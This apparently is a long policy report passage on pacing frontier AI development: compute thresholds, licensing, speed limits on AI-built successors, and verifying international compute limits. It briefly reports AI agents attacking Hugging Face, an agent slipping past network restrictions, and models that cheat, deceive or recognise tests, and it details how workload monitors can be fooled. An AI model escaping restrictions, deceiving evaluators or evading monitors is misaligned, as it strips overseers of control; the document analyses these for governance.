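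Other proposals address the independence of private auditors. Under the bipartisan bill that the Washington Examiner describes, CAISI would license the organisations that audit frontier developers, and a developer that failed to report a hazard its auditors found would pay $1 million per violation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they examine. Licensing would help most if the regulator also assigned the auditors, because a developer that can choose among licensed firms can still choose the most lenient.

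## Limits on training compute and on the pace of AI development

An auditor can examine a model only after a developer has trained at least part of it. By then the developer may already be using it, and a thief may already have copied it. A limit on training compute takes effect before training begins. A limit on pace would control how soon one generation of models can help build the next. The heads of several AI companies now say they want something like this.

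### Why regulators count compute

Large training runs are hard to hide, because their data centres draw as much power as a town. Very few companies can make the specialised chips these data centres use, so a regulator can also ask chipmakers for their customers' names. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, so a rule can apply before there is a dangerous model to steal or release.

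In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that a compute limit applies even to dangers that tests of dangerous abilities miss because nobody thought to test for them. They accept that compute is only a proxy for risk, but say it largely determines what a model can do. By their account, the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

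The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token is usually written *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, are used to predict the token, and about four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

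A training run of about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of California's 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act would require the developer to assess and reduce severe risks, but the model would fall outside California's SB 53. Crossing a threshold gives regulators reason to examine a model but doesn't show that it is dangerous. Regulators can also set thresholds for hardware. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, one of the figures in such proposals, could in theory finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 28 hours.

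### Permission before training

In Europe and California, a developer that exceeds a training-compute threshold takes on duties but doesn't need permission to train. Under a licensing system, it would need permission before training began. It would tell an agency how much compute it planned to use, how it would protect the model, what its previous models had done and what results would make it stop. The agency could grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. Data-centre operators would turn away large jobs from anyone without a licence.

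The main difficulty is that the licensing agency has to judge a model before it exists. It could partly avoid this by licensing a run in stages. A developer might train with a third of the planned compute, let the agency test the result and then apply to use the rest. But some abilities appear late, and reinforcement learning can add more after the licensed run ends. The agency might refuse every application out of caution, or approve every one because it is overworked.

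No major AI power licenses training today. Amodei's proposed legislation would be a partial step towards licensing. It would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He compares compulsory rules for AI with those for aircraft and drugs.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

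Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years and a month.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known historical estimate. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

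Training efficiency is probably improving faster now. METR is confident that the recent near-doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Better methods are therefore the likely explanation. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 13.5-fold. If each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor also adds the same amount of capability, progress 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow by 13.5 to the power of 1.9, or about 140-fold, a year. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold. A developer could then match the 10²⁶ FLOP model after one year with 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

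This is a rough illustration and may well be too high. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Other developers also won't have Anthropic's methods straight away. Still, a regulator who plans for a threefold improvement each year could easily be too slow.

A regulator shouldn't use the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score to adjust a training compute threshold. That price also drops when chips get cheaper, when companies accept lower profits or when engineers make a finished model cheaper to run, so it can fall much faster than the compute needed to train the model.

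The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a full parliamentary vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest recalibrating such thresholds with broad capability tests. When a model reaches a known level on these tests with less compute than the previous record, regulators would lower the threshold. But if they divided a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by three every year, it would be 1.4 × 10²³ after six years. A hundred chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could reach that in 40 days. A rule meant for a few giant companies would then cover universities and small firms. A compute threshold can identify frontier models for a few years, but it can't permanently prevent people from developing a given capability.

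### Compute that a training limit can miss

The formula *C* = 6*ND* gives the compute needed to train a model on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its own attempts, which takes about 2*N* FLOP per token on top of the 6*N* for learning from them. If the model in the earlier example makes ten million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it trains on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens at 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The total is 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3 percent of what pretraining took, but training on that scale could turn a text predictor into a useful agent.

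California counts reinforcement learning compute toward its threshold, and frontier developers now use far more of it than in this example. But counting every operation doesn't solve the problem if some operations add much more capability than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers make largely through reinforcement learning.

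A developer also uses compute each time it runs a model. The example model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and a million tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁷. More reasoning often gives better results on hard problems. With as much compute as it used for training, the developer could generate 60 trillion tokens, enough for 60 million attempts of a million tokens each. A training limit doesn't restrict the compute used to run models, even though that is the compute that matters most if thousands of AI agents are doing AI research.

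Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a further gap. A model with 10¹⁰ parameters trained on 10¹² tokens of a stronger model's answers takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, 200 times less than the example model. It usually won't match the stronger model at everything, but it can get quite close on the tasks in its training data. A limit on large runs therefore works better if developers also stop outsiders from training on their models' answers. Amodei has called for measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

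### Calls to pace the frontier

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The idea became mainstream on July 28, 2026, when 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, lists Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

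The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories explained that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Not all of them had a dramatic slowdown in mind. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball presumably expects progress to accelerate a great deal if nobody intervenes.

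Others wanted the companies to act first. In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked them to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than any government could act.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called outright for slower progress. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

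His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

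Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without his support, Amodei took the second step toward Congress. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on frontier developers:

1. **Risk assessment** when a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
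2. **Testing and auditing** by government agencies or licensed outsiders.
3. **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier developer.
4. **A speed limit** to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier** by tying gains in capability to gains in safety.

The speed limit is the most original of the five as a proposal for federal law, though Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had already suggested that companies adopt "AI development speed limits" in their own policies.

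### How much AI research AI now does

A speed limit on AI-run research is urgent only if AI already does much of that research. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's engineers add to the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't always better code.

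In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and warned that people are bad at estimating this kind of speedup.

The twelvefold figure could still be compatible with METR's much lower estimate that AI alone has sped up progress across the whole company by about 1.7 times. If AI made 45 percent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, overall progress would be 1.7 times faster. Some of the remaining time might be spent waiting for chips to finish an experiment. The remaining work then limits overall progress, which could accelerate sharply if AI learned to do more of that work.

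Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who interprets the results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

OpenAI attributes less of its progress to AI. It says its pretraining progress also sped up steeply in 2026, but mainly because of long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly because of automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders can't resolve this difference. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details could give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating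 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His explanation is reasonable, but the redactions leave lawmakers to limit the pace of a process they can't observe.

### How a speed limit on AI-run research would work

Amodei distinguishes AI that helps people do research from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He calls the second "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Today's models can't do it, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

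Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The company could use the model for safety research during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule and may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

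The rule slows development most when AI is quickly building its own successors, which is also when the danger is greatest. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait allows 26. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the longer waits would probably have affected it this year much more than its own 14-day wait.

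A company that has to wait before using a new model for AI research can keep using its previous one, so the wait only postpones the extra speed the new model would bring. It would also give people time to study the new model before it could tamper with its successor's training, which may matter more than the delay itself.

Lawmakers would have to close two loopholes. A company could split one large improvement into many small updates, none of which counts as "much more capable", so the law would need to apply to the total gain since the last waiting period. The second loophole is the exemption for safety work, which is harder to police. A model that investigates why another model makes mistakes is doing safety research, but its findings may also help engineers build a better agent. Someone, most obviously embedded evaluators, would have to check which model did which work.

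### Limits on capability

For his fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. An agency would block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He doesn't say where the thresholds should be. This approach doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper, but it depends on tests, which a model may recognise, and on honest reporting. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that a determined company couldn't game.

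On November 22, Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent, and 0.70 means 50 percent.

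On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) notes that he didn't name the first limit or a date for it.

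Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would cover gains from better pretraining methods, but it would miss almost all gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and use different training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Applying one limit to all of them would require a shared secret test set and someone trusted to run the test.

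| Limit | What somebody measures | What the rule restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP in a run | Runs above a set total, perhaps without a licence | Better methods make the total obsolete |
| Perplexity | Predictions of unseen text | Pretraining past a set score before a safety milestone | Reinforcement learning adds capability without improving the score |
| Capability | Results on tests such as hacking | Training or use without matching safeguards | Models may recognise tests, and nobody tests for unknown dangers |
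| Waiting period | Days since a new model appeared, and the work it does | Early use of the model to build its successors | Older models carry on, and safety work can also raise capability |

Combining these measures would cover more than any one of them alone. Regulators could use compute to identify the companies that matter, capability tests to decide which models need safeguards, and a waiting period to limit how fast the loop runs.

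### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study them to learn how these faults arise.

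His argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose researchers can do the most useful alignment work between the date when models first show serious misalignment and the date when they become capable of catastrophe. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both dates by six months and left the time between them unchanged. Now that the first date has passed, a six-month pause would delay only the second and add six months of useful research.

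But a pause in 2023 would have given lawmakers, inspectors and diplomats more time. They could have started work before the incidents of 2026 and might now have rules ready. Amodei's reasoning could also justify postponing a slowdown forever, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Supporters of pacing therefore need to say what would justify slowing down and what would justify speeding up again.

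### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The best available list of that work is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

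For loss of control, their priorities include tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested and may hide its abilities or misalignment. They also want ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI. Developers increasingly use such systems, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may not be able to tell whether the supervision works. Other priorities are to assess the risk of losing control, to monitor agents while they run, and to attack groups of agents in tests to see how they fail together.

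Safety work needs more than time. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. A delay would do little at a company that already had good monitors but didn't use them.

Two companies have tried short delays. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It used the time to secure its research environments, test its defences by attacking them and extend monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In September an agent still got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, but a monitor detected it quickly. OpenAI seems to have become much better at noticing escapes after two weeks of work and some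 further weeks of practice, but it is still not good enough at preventing them.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay. Most of these gains are in security, which engineers already know how to improve, and it is less clear whether six weeks can do much for alignment.

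### If rivals don't slow down

A company or country that slows down loses some of its lead. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Casper and Mindermann estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

Without an agreement, a leader can delay the frontier by at most about the length of its lead. If the leader is nine months ahead and halves its speed while its rival continues at the same pace as before, the rival catches up after 18 months. In that time the leader has made nine months of progress instead of 18, so the frontier is nine months behind where it would have been.

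If the leader slows down, however, its rival may slow down too, because companies that are behind copy published methods and distil stronger models. Amodei would protect the American lead by tightening controls on chip exports and guarding models against theft. These measures could buy time, but they also make the third step of his plan harder. China's state-run Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to keep China down through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". If the Chinese government believes this, it has little reason to join.

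Within the United States, a lead of a few months allows only a short pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. This is why Amodei wants a law, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing between American companies, though not between countries.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Another objection is that a pause could make progress more abrupt. While training stops, companies keep buying chips and improving their methods through small experiments. If compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold during a one-year pause, the first run after the pause could use the equivalent of 13.5 times the compute of the last run before it. Researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

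Even so, the company ends the year no further ahead than it would have been without a pause, and probably less far ahead, since it had no better model to help with the research. The jump is dangerous because it is large, and regulators could reduce it by limiting how much larger each training run may be than the last. They could also slow training without stopping it. Unlike a pause, a waiting period between generations keeps the chips in use and still produces a series of models to study.

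### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a promise by three rivals not to train a better model looks a lot like such an agreement. Good motives may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its defence that competition would endanger public safety. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

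Agreeing on safety standards carries less legal risk for companies than agreeing to limit output. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. The surest solution is a statutory limit, because companies can obey it without having to agree on one among themselves.

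The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to pace development. A reader of its blog objected that no existing law gives the government that power. Existing law probably gives it some power to do so, but less than the project thinks. The government relied on export controls when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and Fortune reports that it also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those powers concern access to finished models, and would be much harder to apply to how a company uses a model in its own research.

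### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation in their own favor, often by making it too expensive for others to compete. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. But a sincere company can still ask for rules that happen to protect it, and Anthropic now has shareholders to please. It raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

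Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei's plan for aligning AI doesn't cover aligning the officials who could switch it off.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A licence for large training runs protects companies that already have one, because newcomers must satisfy the agency before they can compete. A limit on the pace of development does roughly the reverse, because it holds back the leader while others catch up. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm even when they comply, none of which a company would want if it only wanted protection. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can block any model can also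 do favours, so it would need published criteria and courts that could overrule it.

### Benefits that arrive later

Slower progress also delays cures and cheaper goods. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that more capable AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that pacing delays this by six months. About 3 million people would then die whom AI would have saved. In a world of 8 billion people, pacing would still save more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 0.2 points.

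Both figures are small next to the risks that many AI researchers estimate, even without counting future generations. But the delay has to reduce the risk by that much, and it won't if companies spend the time preparing a larger training run. Slowing development also gives up fewer benefits than the example suggests, because hospitals and laboratories can keep using the models they already have, and most are still learning how to use them.

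## How limits could be verified between rival states

A government that limits its own training runs falls behind if a rival only pretends to do the same. An agreement between, say, the United States and China would therefore need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping to the agreed limit. Neither government would let foreign inspectors see everything, though that would be the simplest method. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits on a memory card, so an inspector who could read the parameters could steal the model. The data centres may also do military work, and a full list of their addresses would help an enemy plan an attack.

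Each side has to show that its declared chips did only what it says they did, and that it has no hidden chips that could break the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems because they need different tools. Sensors and sample checks can verify how declared chips are used, while satellites and supply records help find hidden ones.

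### Chip production and sales records

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore log each new chip and follow it to a data centre.

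Records are less complete for chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, though about a million might remain unaccounted for. Buyers can also hide who has the chips by using front companies or reselling quietly. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen.

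China also makes its own chips, which were projected to take half of its AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A register of TSMC's output would not include them, so China would have to admit inspectors to its factories. A secret factory for frontier chips is not a serious worry yet, because such plants are too large and complex to hide. Sales records already exist, but no system tracks every chip from factory to data centre. Creating one would require cooperation more than new technology.

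### Registration and inspection of data centres

Each party would register its data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start doing this immediately if they gave inspectors access.

If inspectors find 9,000 chips in a building registered for 10,000, they know that something is wrong. But counting chips doesn't help them find unregistered buildings or tell what software the chips are running. Where no method can show what the chips are running, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is crude, but it doesn't require anyone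 to reveal models or code.

A treaty could exempt small sites to save effort, but several sites of about 5,000 chips each could train one model together over long-distance links. Inspectors might therefore have to visit many small sites.

### Satellites and electricity records

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. It usually needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

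Electricity records can also fail to identify a data centre. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and a small data centre would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Power records also require the local utility's help, whereas satellites are already in use and need no permission from the country below. A government could evade both methods by putting its chips in a large factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

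### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so they would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The table also shows a hypothetical newer chip that is two and a half times as fast.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | Time at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
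|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 12 days |

Faster chips give inspectors less time to find the site. With a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, they catch the 289-day run 63 percent of the time but the 116-day run only 33 percent of the time. Faster chips can also make the site smaller. Four thousand of them do the work of 10,000 older ones, and even if each draws twice as much power, the site needs only 8 megawatts, which makes it too small for satellites to detect reliably.

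Better training methods help the cheater in the same way. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years 1,000 of the older chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in 322 days.

A lower limit prevents more if everybody obeys it, but it is much easier to break in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals whose strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A thousand of the older chips would pass the lowest limit in 29 days, while 10,000 of them would need almost eight years to pass the highest.

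### Devices in and beside the chips

A chip could count its own operations and report a signed total. This could give inspectors the most detailed picture of how it is used, but both sides would have to trust that the manufacturer had left no back door and the operator had not tampered with the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development.

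Inspectors could instead place their own sensor beside the chip. Training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use, which dips briefly each time the chip stops processing data to update the model's parameters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from ordinary model use and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

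They then tried to disguise the training in four ways, and tested an improved version of the software on each disguise without exposing it to that disguise beforehand. The software still detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed small, partial updates with ordinary use, and the software detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. With a 69 percent slowdown, a 289-day run would take more than two and a half years.

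In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used only recordings of permitted work to build a monitor that flags anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is impressive for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, monitoring 10,000 chips individually would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

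Kimpson also found a serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record normal work, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. Adding just 90 seconds of training to the data used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of training, and the monitor showed no sign of a fault.

Another approach is to record the data entering and leaving an AI cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose splitting the light in every optical fibre and computing a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Inspectors would keep only the fingerprints, but could later demand the data behind any of them for a check in a secure facility. If the operator substituted different data, the fingerprints would not match. Nobody has yet built the demonstration device,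 though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop it in a few months.

An even simpler method might be to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A 1,000-word answer takes up a few kilobytes, while a full set of updates to a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. A slow link could therefore carry answers to customers but would make it impractical to train a large model across many groups. Engineers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the permitted speed would probably have to fall over time.

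### Re-running samples of declared work

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector could pick a segment of the run at random, repeat it with the same code and data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the segments, 60 random checks would find at least one fake about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

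The inspector would need the developer's code and data to do this, so the check has to take place in a data centre that neither side can use to steal them. No such data centre exists, but MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that combines network taps with isolated facilities that re-run random samples. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that checking checkpoints takes little computing power but gives only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger assurance, but they need much more computing power.

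Repeating the same computation on AI chips often gives slightly different results, so inspectors must accept small mismatches, and a cheater may be able to hide something in them. Sampling also can't detect work that the operator never declared, so inspectors would compare the declared work with the total time the chips were available. At a site with 100,000 of the older chips, if the records accounted for 95 percent of this time, the unexplained time would be equivalent to running 5,000 chips continuously, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 579 days.

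### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Interviewers may also notice when two employees describe the same project differently. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing and interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

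Paying informants may help. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026) reports that they would receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. But an informant in an authoritarian state risks prison, and no reward makes up for that risk unless the informant can leave the country. A government could also confine a project to a few loyal people, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

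Intelligence agencies can already use spies, intercepted messages and hacking without anyone's permission, and they might find a hidden site that inspectors would never visit. But a government that publishes its evidence may expose its source, and if it publishes nothing, other countries have to take its word.

### What several imperfect methods catch together

If four verification methods each catch 40 percent of violations and fail independently, the probability that all four miss a violation is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Together they catch about 87 percent. This is why Baker and colleagues recommend independent layers of verification.

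Real methods share blind spots. Satellites and power records, for example, both work only on large sites, so both miss a small one. Suppose half of all violations happen at carelessly hidden sites, where each method succeeds 70 percent of the time, and half at well-hidden sites, where each succeeds 10 percent of the time. Each method still catches 40 percent on average. But the four together catch 99 percent of violations at the carelessly hidden sites and 34 percent at the well-hidden ones, or 67 percent overall. A capable state will choose a well-hidden site, so the chance of catching it would be 34 percent.

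Using more methods also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of the four methods has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about an honest country in a given year, the country has a 19 percent chance of facing at least one that year. The parties would need an agreed way to investigate an alarm before anyone treated it as proof of a violation.

### Why research is harder to check than chips

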